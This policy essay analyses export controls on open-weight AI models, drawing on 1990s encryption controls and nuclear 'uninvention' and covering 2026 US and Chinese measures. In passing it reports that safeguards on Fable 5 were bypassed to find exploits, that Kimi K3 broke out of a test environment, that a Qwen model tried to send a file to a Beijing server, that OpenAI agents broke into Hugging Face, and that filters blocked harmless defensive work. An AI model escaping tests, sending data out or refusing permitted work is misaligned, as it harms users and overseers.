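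Companies have further reasons to avoid a withdrawn model, because the developer no longer fixes faults, adapts the software to new chips or answers questions. A bank that has to explain to auditors where its software comes from would struggle to justify using a leaked file, and might hesitate even over a lawful copy of a model that the developer has withdrawn. Institutions that already run the model on their own hardware are in a stronger position, because it keeps working as before.

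The largest models also need expensive machines. The table shows how much memory their weights alone take up at 16 bits per parameter and after compression to 4 bits.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice-TTS, smaller version | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | under 1 GB |
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 130 GB | 33 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

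A phone could hold the compressed speech model, and an enthusiast with two good graphics cards could run the compressed LLaMA. Kimi K3's weights alone, at four bits, would fill ten data-centre chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. Running it would take two eight-chip servers, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A surviving copy is of little use to someone who can neither buy nor rent such hardware.

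Better compression lowers this barrier. lvwerra reports that the company Prism ML claims to store a model in 1.125 bits per weight while keeping about 90 per cent of its ability. At that rate, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up less than 4 gigabytes, and Kimi K3 would fit on three data-centre chips instead of ten. The method may not work as well on a model a hundred times larger.

### How soon an old copy stops mattering

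A surviving copy of a withdrawn model works as well as before, but newer models overtake it. Even if it matched the leading model on the day of its withdrawal, users who need the best available model would soon want a newer one. A laboratory that builds its own models on the copy would also fall behind, though further training could close part of the gap.

Other users stay with old models for years. ZXC172, who uploaded an archive of Stable Diffusion 1.5, warns in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* that the model is several major generations behind, but the volunteers' copy still has millions of downloads. Lambert and Brand likewise find that American language models remain relatively popular long after their release. People have built tools and fine-tuned versions around familiar models, and many tasks don't get harder from one year to the next.

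Some harmful uses of a model don't get harder as the model ages. An old image generator makes abusive pictures as easily as it did when it was released, and a speech model that can imitate a voice will still fool a listener who doesn't expect it. But an old model becomes less useful for hacking when defenders use newer models to find and fix the flaws it can find, although systems that nobody updates stay exposed.

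### American encryption controls in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the recipient needs to unscramble the message. An attacker who knows the method but not the key can try every possible key, and each additional bit in the key doubles the number to try. The last column assumes a machine that tests 100 billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
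|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 11 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 8 days |
| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10³³ | More than a million billion years |

For most of the 1990s, American companies could freely export mass-market encryption software only if it used weak keys, typically 40 bits long. Until late 1996, the government classed stronger products as munitions. President Clinton then moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which allowed exports of 56-bit products from companies that promised to develop "key recovery", a way for officials to obtain users' keys. Netscape and Microsoft could sell browsers with strong encryption at home but had to offer most foreign customers a weaker version.

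US export controls on encryption did not stop foreigners from reading about encryption methods. In the 1970s, the US government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which uses 56-bit keys. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, described a stronger method called Blowfish in 1993. By 1999, at least 36 foreign products used Blowfish, at least 54 used a Swiss method called IDEA, and at least 123 used Triple DES, which applies DES three times.

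Those counts come from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), the best-known survey of the foreign market. Researchers at George Washington University and the security company Network Associates searched the web and trade magazines and asked for information on internet forums. They found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, led by Britain with 139 and Germany with 104. That was 149 more than a December 1997 survey had found. Their database also listed 512 foreign companies that made or distributed such products.

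### What the survey established

Hoffman and colleagues showed that many foreign developers wrote and sold encryption software while the controls were in force. Some built products that took advantage of the weak encryption in American exports. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that encrypted a browser's traffic with 128-bit keys when the browser itself supported only 40-bit keys. The German company Brokat used strong encryption to enter internet banking. According to a 1998 report by advisers to the US government, which Hoffman and colleagues reproduce, Brokat held half of the European market after about four years in business.

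There was much less evidence on quality. The researchers had obtained some foreign products over the years and judged them comparable to American ones on average, but they wrote only two short paragraphs about this and gave no test results. They counted a product as strong if it used one of five encryption methods with long keys. Only 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, met that standard. Even a strong method gives little protection if a programmer applies it badly, for example by choosing keys that an attacker can guess.

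The survey is even weaker evidence of how many people used the products, because it counted each program once, whether it had ten customers or ten million. Hoffman and colleagues described nine successful companies, but chose them as examples of serious competitors. They also acknowledged that further work was needed to separate the effect of the controls from that of the internet's growth. Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group that opposed the controls, paid for part of the research, and Network Associates itself sold encryption products.

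A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency found that American software still dominated world markets. The agencies suspected that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed. Customers had no good way to check, so some chose a foreign product that only looked stronger. The agencies also concluded that the export controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software. Because these agencies administered or benefited from the controls, their findings need as much caution as the survey's. The two sets of findings are compatible, since a foreign bank that wanted strong encryption could buy it while an ordinary office kept using the weak version that came with its American software.

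### The relaxation of 2000

In January 2000 the United States began to allow exports of most commercial encryption, with keys of any length, after a one-time technical review. Programmers could also post open-source encryption code online if they notified the government. The US Department of Commerce's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) mentions only two specialised kinds of item that still needed a licence under the relaxed rules: code-breaking tools and products designed to let customers add their own encryption.

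In 2001 the US Department of Commerce argued that encryption export controls could still be "very effective", because a core group of leading companies supplied much of the world's encryption and the countries gaining the ability to make advanced products were mostly friendly to the United States. An agency could be expected to defend its own rules this way. Still, the department did not justify relaxing the controls by saying they were futile, and the government had other reasons to relax them, including lost sales for American companies and the growing need for security in online commerce. The relaxation therefore does not prove that the controls had failed to slow foreigners down.

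*Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (Schneier, 2016) found 619 organisations that sold encryption products, two-thirds of them outside the United States. This shows how widely the ability to make such products had spread by 2016. However, American companies had been exporting them freely for sixteen years, so the survey doesn't show how much of that spread happened under export controls.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

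A good programmer with a published description of Blowfish could write a working version on an ordinary computer. This mainly required skilled labour, which is why companies in Estonia and Iceland could appear in the survey. By contrast, a laboratory that has read DeepSeek's report on V4-Pro still needs about 10,000 chips for a month to complete a comparable main training run, on the assumptions used earlier. About a dozen organisations have models near the open frontier, compared with the hundreds that could make encryption software.

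That concentration makes a halt more likely to work. The Commerce Department's argument about a core group of suppliers applies better to frontier models than it did to encryption, but only if the country imposing the halt is home to most of those suppliers, as China is for open releases.

Encryption also reached a point where it was good enough. For practical purposes, a foreign product with 112-bit keys protected a message as well as anything an American company might sell the following year. Foreign developers therefore had to catch up only once, whereas developers of AI models have to keep catching up because the best models keep improving.

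In other respects, a halt on AI exports would be harder to sustain than the encryption controls were. Encryption customers often couldn't tell a weak product from a strong one, so many stayed with familiar American brands, whereas language model users can compare two models in an afternoon, and many switch readily. A single download can also give a foreign company a finished frontier model that took years to develop, so one leak would undermine the halt more than exporting one encryption program undermined the earlier controls.

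The encryption controls seem to have mostly affected customers without a strong need for security, who accepted the default. Customers with a strong need found alternatives. An AI halt could divide users in the same way, as Commey's model of several routes to a capability suggests.

### Knowledge that people carry

Encryption spread easily because a written description was nearly enough to reproduce it. Nuclear weapons are the classic counterexample. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on historical records and weapons designers' recollections to argue that much of the necessary knowledge was never written down. They called this tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words or symbols and perhaps nobody can. They contrasted it with explicit knowledge, which can be stored in documents or computer files and passed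 to strangers (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

The two sociologists concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense have been uninvented, even though the physics would still be in libraries. A country that later wanted such weapons would have to reinvent part of the craft rather than copy it.

An article in The Independent uses the American atomic bomb project as its main example. The project's physicists expected the hard part to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

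It is hard to tell how much the need for tacit knowledge limits the spread of weapons, because other requirements are scarce too. Dennis's incomplete list in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* includes nuclear material, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. A weapons programme may take fifteen years because it lacks experienced designers or because it lacks plutonium.

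Training a frontier model is more like this than like writing encryption software, because it requires scarce equipment, a large organisation and people who have done it before. The technical reports leave out details that other teams have to work out themselves, as the DAPO team did when it repeated DeepSeek's method.

However, AI engineers can acquire missing know-how faster than bomb designers could. They can test many ideas on a small model within hours, while full nuclear tests were rare and expensive. They also take their experience with them when they change companies. A lack of tacit knowledge would mainly hold back newcomers, such as national projects and small start-ups, because the leading American laboratories already have experienced staff.

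The need for tacit knowledge does not make it easier to recall models that are already public. Building a frontier model takes great skill, but running one takes very little because training has already stored the results of that skill in the weights. Unlike a finished bomb, the weights can also be copied easily.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's uninvention also depends on design work stopping. Under an export halt, Chinese laboratories would keep training models for domestic use, and American and European laboratories would keep training their own. The skills would survive both inside and outside China, and foreign newcomers could still learn them by hiring someone with experience.

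## How developers and users responded to the controls of 2026

The United States and China both moved to control exports of AI models in 2026, but neither government had withheld any open weights by early December. An American order in June cut off two closed models for less than three weeks. China's October draft was still a proposal, although companies already had to register exports. The year's events show how customers react when they lose a model and how developers behave when they expect controls, but not how developers elsewhere would respond to a halt on open weights.

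### The June order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of the same model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive security work. On 12 June the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

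Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence for any transfer of the models and a separate application for each transaction, according to a June bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. A company that sells to the public could hardly apply for every transaction, so the requirement amounted to a ban. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality.

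The letter did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. GPT-5.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 all found the same vulnerabilities, and at least eight models could write the same exploit code.

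If those tests are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get from a Chinese model, which is the situation the foreign-availability test is meant to identify. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and officials may have worried about what else the same technique could unlock.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint testing. Lutnick publicly explained the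 decision by saying that two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

The order lasted 18 days. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with a filter that blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. Officials could bargain with Anthropic because it still held the weights and could switch the model off, add a safeguard and switch it back on.

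### Whether customers moved to open models

*Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), published four days after the order, suggested that the order could greatly increase the use of open models, including Chinese ones. Z.ai had just released GLM-5.2 and took the opportunity to say that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday. Investors had a new model to react to as well as the order, so the rise is poor evidence of what customers did.

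Gordon also notes that Chinese companies supplied the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the previous week. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the Friday evening of that week, so nearly all of this use came before the order. Price is a simpler explanation for the ranking. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $50 from Fable 5. In Lambert and Brand's data, Chinese models already had most of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January.

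The order was a weak test of whether customers would switch. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few companies had probably built much on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the easiest replacement for most customers was probably Opus 4.8 or a rival American service. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber defences.

Any larger effect would come later, when organisations choose which models to build on next. Triolo, the consultant, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to look at Mistral, the Canadian company Cohere and capable Chinese open models until the US government clarified its criteria. That is plausible, because a customer who has seen a hosted model disappear overnight has a new reason to want its own copy. However, the order ended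 two weeks after he made this forecast.

A halt on open weights would also affect different people than the order did. Fable's customers lost the model at once because they had never held the weights, but most could move to another company's API. Under a halt, users who need their own copy could not switch to an API, though they could keep using their existing models for months while they looked for an alternative.

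The order also could not show whether other developers would replicate a withheld model, because it lasted only eighteen days, less time than the main training run of any recent frontier model. OpenAI and Google already had competing products, and Anthropic had never planned to publish Fable's weights, so the order created no new need for developers of open models to meet.

### Chinese releases from July to October

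Reports of the Chinese commerce ministry's talks with AI companies appeared on 7 July. The next day, Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that analysts thought new rules might be close. One of them, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, said China might decide, as the United States had, that the strongest models were too dangerous to release, especially with open weights.

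Chinese companies kept publishing model weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Xi spoke at the World AI Conference between those dates. People who quoted his call to encourage open source often left out his next point, which Webster translates as "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Webster concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two goals. He also reasoned that officials must have considered the risk of releasing K3 acceptable, since the government could have stopped it.

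A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang one reason why they might. The engineer said that few people have the hardware to run such a large model on a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has that hardware, already has stronger models.

Chinese legal scholars were meanwhile discussing a compromise. At a roundtable convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Basic open technology would require only an information filing by the developer, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would generally stay closed. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining similar ideas to the public. The October draft divides technologies into exempt, restricted and prohibited categories,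 which is much the same pattern.

Alibaba became more open during this period. It announced Qwen3.8-Max at the start of August and published the weights about a week later. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* notes that no earlier model in Max, Alibaba's top tier, had downloadable weights. The open version handled only text, while the hosted one could also interpret images. On 26 August Alibaba published the weights of the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026). Alibaba had attended the July talks, but they evidently did not stop it from publishing its best model.

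### After the draft

Within a week of the draft, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising overseas use. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this an approval, although the interim rule only requires companies to register. Neither company replied to Reuters' questions, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*.

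MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some it has yet to release, for both open publication and overseas licensing, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Lawyers had been unsure whether open releases needed registration, but at least one company seems to have registered them, some before launch. The speed of the process suggests that officials wanted to reassure foreign users, though they have not yet faced a case they might want to refuse.

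Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was a better test of the draft. Moonshot announced the model on 24 October, eight days after the draft, and published the weights on 5 November. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the draft's limit of two trillion. It ranked first among open models and thirteenth overall in an independent ranking based on more than 17,500 real user sessions, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The draft therefore did not prevent a Chinese company from advancing the open frontier.

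The table lists four Chinese launches since July that exceed the parameter limit.

| Model | Parameters | Launch | Weights published | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 16 July | 27 July | 11 days |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Early August | August (text only) | About a week |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 24 October | 5 November | 12 days |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | 16 November | Withheld | – |

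Companies had some reason to publish weights quickly after the draft of 16 October, because it exempts weights that are already public. A model published before the final rules take effect would never need a licence. But Moonshot doesn't seem to have rushed, since it took one day longer to publish K3.1 Pro's weights than K3's. IT之家's table of benchmark scores includes a DeepSeek model labelled 1017, apparently for 17 October, the day after the draft. Even if DeepSeek released the model that day, it must have trained it earlier. The promise of automatic licences may have made companies feel less need to hurry.

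### Models with weaker hacking skills

Developers changed the content of their releases more clearly than the timing. Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement learning, while keeping general programming. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, so Moonshot had slowed the growth of this skill but not reversed it.

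Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Its published scores are consistent with that aim if the frontier includes closed models. On ExploitBench, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 74.7, while the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 91.0 and 100. But GLM-5.3, one of the strongest earlier open models, scored 54.4, so a foreign attacker who needs to run a model privately may have gained a good deal from K3.1 Pro's release.

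Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out at the launch that nobody outside Moonshot could check the company's figures until it released the weights. Outsiders can now test the published model but not the unfiltered version, so they still can't verify the size of the reduction. They can also fine-tune the published model on hacking material to restore some of what Moonshot removed, if they can afford the hardware.

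Ding and Anderson report, without giving scores, that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba's launch post for Qwen4-Max describes a similar approach. According to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, the company kept training data on finding and fixing flaws and removed data meant to improve attacks.

Moonshot must have made its decision before the draft, which would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code. It could hardly have filtered its data, repeated the reinforcement learning and compared two versions in eight days. But officials had been working on the catalogue since the first half of the year and had consulted companies about it, so firms may still have been responding to rules they expected.

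They had other reasons too. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. American companies were also restricting their most capable hacking models, though Chinese rules did not apply to them. Alibaba removed attack data from a model whose weights it was not releasing, so it cannot have done this only to make open weights exportable.

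### Why Alibaba closed its flagship

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after public comments on the draft closed. It withheld the model's weights and promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max three months earlier, so the change looked like a response to the draft.

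Over a longer period, opening Qwen3.8-Max looks like the exception. Alibaba had kept its top-tier models closed since late 2025, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. One of them, Qwen3-Max, had one trillion parameters, half the limit that officials later proposed. Cheung and Wang summarise Chinese media reports from January 2026 of a dispute inside the company. The technical team wanted to publish the weights in full, while managers cared more about revenue from the API. Cheung and Wang think the disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. The dispute came months before anyone reported talks about export limits.

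Moonshot's decision to publish its weights is also evidence that the draft rule was not the main reason Alibaba withheld its own. Both companies had models above two trillion parameters, and both faced the same proposed rule and the same promise of an automatic licence. Alibaba can sell access through its large cloud business, while a less established company may need open weights to find customers. A product director at Z.ai said in 2025 that American customers "just don't accept your API" if the company is Chinese.

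Commercial strategy is a more likely reason for Alibaba to have kept the Qwen4-Max weights than anything officials said at the July talks. Officials may have told Alibaba things they did not tell Moonshot, but Z.ai also attended the talks, and it published GLM-5.3 in August after its own security reviews. The draft may still have strengthened the case of the Alibaba managers who wanted to keep the weights.

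Foreign users may not have lost much when Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max. According to Stan, Alibaba's own charts show it scoring 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming benchmark, while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. By that measure, foreign users could still download a better model, as the probability model would predict while several willing developers remain.

### New open weights from elsewhere

Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in the same week that Moonshot published those of K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. PYMNTS, which covers payments and finance, presents both models as close to the best closed ones and reports that both companies pitch finance as a core use. If Large 4 is also competitive at programming and long agent tasks, Mistral joins Meta and Thinking Machines as a third publisher outside China. The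 earlier example assumed that each of these developers takes 24 months on average to publish a comparable model. Under that assumption, adding a third developer would shorten the wait under a Chinese halt from 12 months to eight.

Mistral cannot have built Large 4 in response to the draft, which was only about three weeks old. Meta cannot have built Muse Spark Open in response either, because the model came out in October and Meta must have trained it before then. Some other new models would not replace a frontier model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, for example, turns recorded calls into text.

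Government programmes are further from producing a replacement. Before the June order, South Korea had started a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models. The founder of the Korean start-up Upstage responded to the order by calling for as much self-reliance as possible. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, predicted that Middle Eastern countries would try to build their own models. India and the Gulf states were also funding national projects before October. These plans could eventually add developers, but they won't give foreign users a replacement until a project publishes competitive weights. In the United States, the Manhattan Institute's scheme for regular open releases is only a proposal.

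A lack of new projects by December would be weak evidence of how the rest of the world would respond to a halt. The best Chinese weights were still free, so foreign companies had no more customers to win than before, and governments could treat the risk as hypothetical.

### Telling policy from business strategy

Once the rules take effect, the most useful comparison will be between how Chinese developers treat Chinese and foreign customers. A company that wants to protect its API revenue has reason to withhold the weights from both, while an export control applies only abroad. If Alibaba installed Qwen4-Max on Chinese banks' servers but refused foreign banks willing to pay the same price, the rules would probably be the cause. If it refused everyone, commercial strategy would be the better explanation.

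The parameter limit offers another test of whether the rules matter. If they do, companies should publish models just below two trillion parameters and withhold those just above, or design models to fit under the limit. A company acting for commercial reasons would keep its best-selling model closed at any size, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. A size limit doesn't loosen as a model ages, but such a company might publish an old flagship once it had a better one to sell, as xAI did with Grok-2.

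Officials could also slow releases without refusing any. Moonshot's waits of 11 and 12 days are a baseline. If the wait grew to two or three months for models above the limit but stayed short for smaller ones, official review would be a reasonable explanation. If several companies closed their models in the same month, the cause would be harder to identify, because they also face the American restrictions on chips and distillation. Release dates for the hosted versions would help, since the American restrictions would delay those versions and an export halt would not.

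## Arguments over whether a delay is worth its cost

A halt that cannot stop open-weight models from spreading may still be worth imposing for the delay. Based on data up to May 2026, a Chinese halt would have made people outside China wait about nine months longer for an equally capable open model. Supporters of restrictions argue that defenders could use such a delay to patch systems and test safeguards while fewer people have a dangerous capability. Opponents reply that a halt also takes tools away from defenders and researchers, and reduces the influence of the country that imposes it.

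### Time for defenders

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner describes the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when almost anyone can get it, which gives defenders time to prepare. Operators of critical infrastructure could rework their security, software makers could build the newest models' capabilities into defensive products, and governments could plan for recovery from a large attack. Against biological weapons, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring. She calls these ideas sketches, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

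The value of a delay depends on how long such preparations take. Suppose defenders need D months after a capability first appears in a closed model, and open models reach it after L months. If D is longer than L, attackers have

D − L

months in which they can download the capability and the defences are not ready. In May 2026 the lag was about six months, and a Chinese halt would have raised it to about 15.

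| Time defenders need | Exposure with a 6-month lag | Exposure with a 15-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | None |
| 18 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| 36 months | 30 months | 21 months |

Fixing flaws in widely used software might belong in the top row. Defences against an engineered virus belong nearer the bottom. Anthropic says they would take years to build even in the best case, and cites the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. A nine-month delay would not be long enough to finish them. But if malicious users made attempts at a steady rate, the delay would mean 30 per cent fewer attempts before the defences were ready, which matters if one success could start a pandemic.

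Most of this benefit comes from keeping the capability away from attackers who have few other ways to get it. *Model Panic*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, objects that restricting one provider may not control a capability, but only determine who can use it easily and who must look elsewhere. Supporters of delay could accept this point, since a spy agency will look elsewhere but a lone criminal may not bother.

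Toner herself argues against relying on nonproliferation. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down weights and building in safeguards. She says a policy aimed at the frontier concerns only the most expensive systems of the day, which few organisations can build. But the cost of reaching a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to attack a power grid, keeps falling, so a policy aimed at that capability has to cover more developers and cheaper hardware every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

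She does support limited, targeted efforts to delay wide availability, and says the usual lag between closed models and open equivalents is already valuable. A temporary halt on models with a known dangerous skill would fit her argument, but a permanent halt on all frontier weights would fit it poorly, because foreigners would get each withheld capability anyway and the restrictions would never end.

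Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will always be long enough. AI may advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or someone may find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A halt could do nothing about the second danger. A delay also doesn't make anyone prepare. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, argues that export controls at best give a country time, and that their value depends on how the country uses it. He is writing about American chip controls, but his point is a bigger problem for a Chinese halt, because Beijing would create the delay while foreign hospitals and utilities would have to do most of the patching.

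### What a halt takes away

Cyber defenders also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead, CBS News reports. At least one was Chinese, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Even if a halt still allowed remote access to models, that access would therefore not fully replace open weights in security work.

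Stout argues that a $200 monthly subscription cannot protect billions of devices, whereas local open models could look for phishing messages and sort through security logs. Those jobs rarely need a frontier model, though, and older open models would stay in circulation after a halt. Defenders would lose out mainly in harder work, such as finding unknown flaws before attackers do. In terms of the table, a halt that adds nine months to the lag reduces exposure only if it slows defenders by less than nine months.

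A halt would also make outside scrutiny harder. Researchers who hold a model's weights can study its internals and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, which an API does not guarantee. Scrutiny of Chinese models has been useful. For example, an article in Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams from CAISI, the American government's testing centre, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. A government could preserve some scrutiny during a halt by giving outside auditors access, but foreign researchers would then need its permission.

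The effect on users' loyalty depends on which country imposes the halt. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* accepts that export controls may gain time, but warns that if an American halt sent users to Chinese models, China would gain the commercial returns and lasting influence over standards and security. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise predicts that domestic rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them.

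Buyers seem to notice such restrictions. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued that the Biden rule gave countries with restricted access to American technology a reason to develop open models, because the controls did not cover published weights. After the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, Japan's Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls", and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare, a journal of law and national security. Both announcements show how suppliers wanted to present themselves, which is weaker evidence than customers switching suppliers would be.

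A Chinese halt would hurt the customers who had turned to open weights for independence. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclose how they were built, 19 start from an existing open model and four more combine that approach with training from scratch. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a commentary for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Vivek Chilukuri, a co-author of the index, treats the October draft as a potential shift in China's longstanding support for open weights.

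Sharma (2026) explains in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that a halt would affect these projects, even though they could keep every model they had, because they depend on the next release. She compares China's open models with the cheap network equipment that Huawei sold abroad, which gave China influence mainly because customers had to keep coming back. She considers the dependence on Chinese models shallow for now, since a ministry could retrain on an American model within months, and some South-East Asian projects deliberately use both countries' models. A halt would give the other projects a reason to use both too.

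A halt by the United States alone in 2026 does not look worthwhile. It would have brought these downsides without delaying the spread of the most capable open-weight models. A Chinese halt would cause a real delay, but China also has far more foreign users to lose.

### The same delay for different aims

A government may want to prevent misuse, protect trade secrets, keep a strategic lead or gain leverage over other countries. ChinaTalk sorts the AI entries in China's draft by whether they mainly protect intellectual property or state security. Xi Jinping does not separate the two, and said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property is itself a matter of national security. Even so, a nine-month delay would help some of these four aims much more than others.

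The delay's value against misuse depends on how well defenders use the extra time. The halt has to cover friendly countries as well as hostile ones, because one leaked copy would defeat it. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that the halt also doesn't address misuse at home.

A halt on exporting weights gives trade secrets only limited protection. The secrets hardest to replace, such as training data, usually stay private even when a laboratory publishes its weights. Competitors can also keep distilling the model if remote access continues. A government worried about secrets would do better to control unpublished code and foreign takeovers, which China's draft also covers.

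An export halt can preserve a strategic lead only if the country imposing it has one. The best American closed models are stronger than any Chinese open model, so withholding Chinese weights would do little to slow OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's main fear is that an authoritarian government will have the most powerful AI. It considers it irrelevant whether such a government's models are open, since the government might give the most dangerous one only to its army and secret police. Restrictions can also shorten a lead by encouraging rivals to invest. Stout cites a study by Ernest Liu and colleagues of export controls on China that the United States introduced in 2007. Imports of the targeted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies.

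If a country is ahead in spreading its technology, its lead may lie in how many people use it. Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, describes a choice between guarding an advantage and spreading the technology so widely that others come to rely on it. China has mostly chosen to spread its models. One practical reason, according to Cheung and Wang, is that open weights help offset its shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a popular model to design for.

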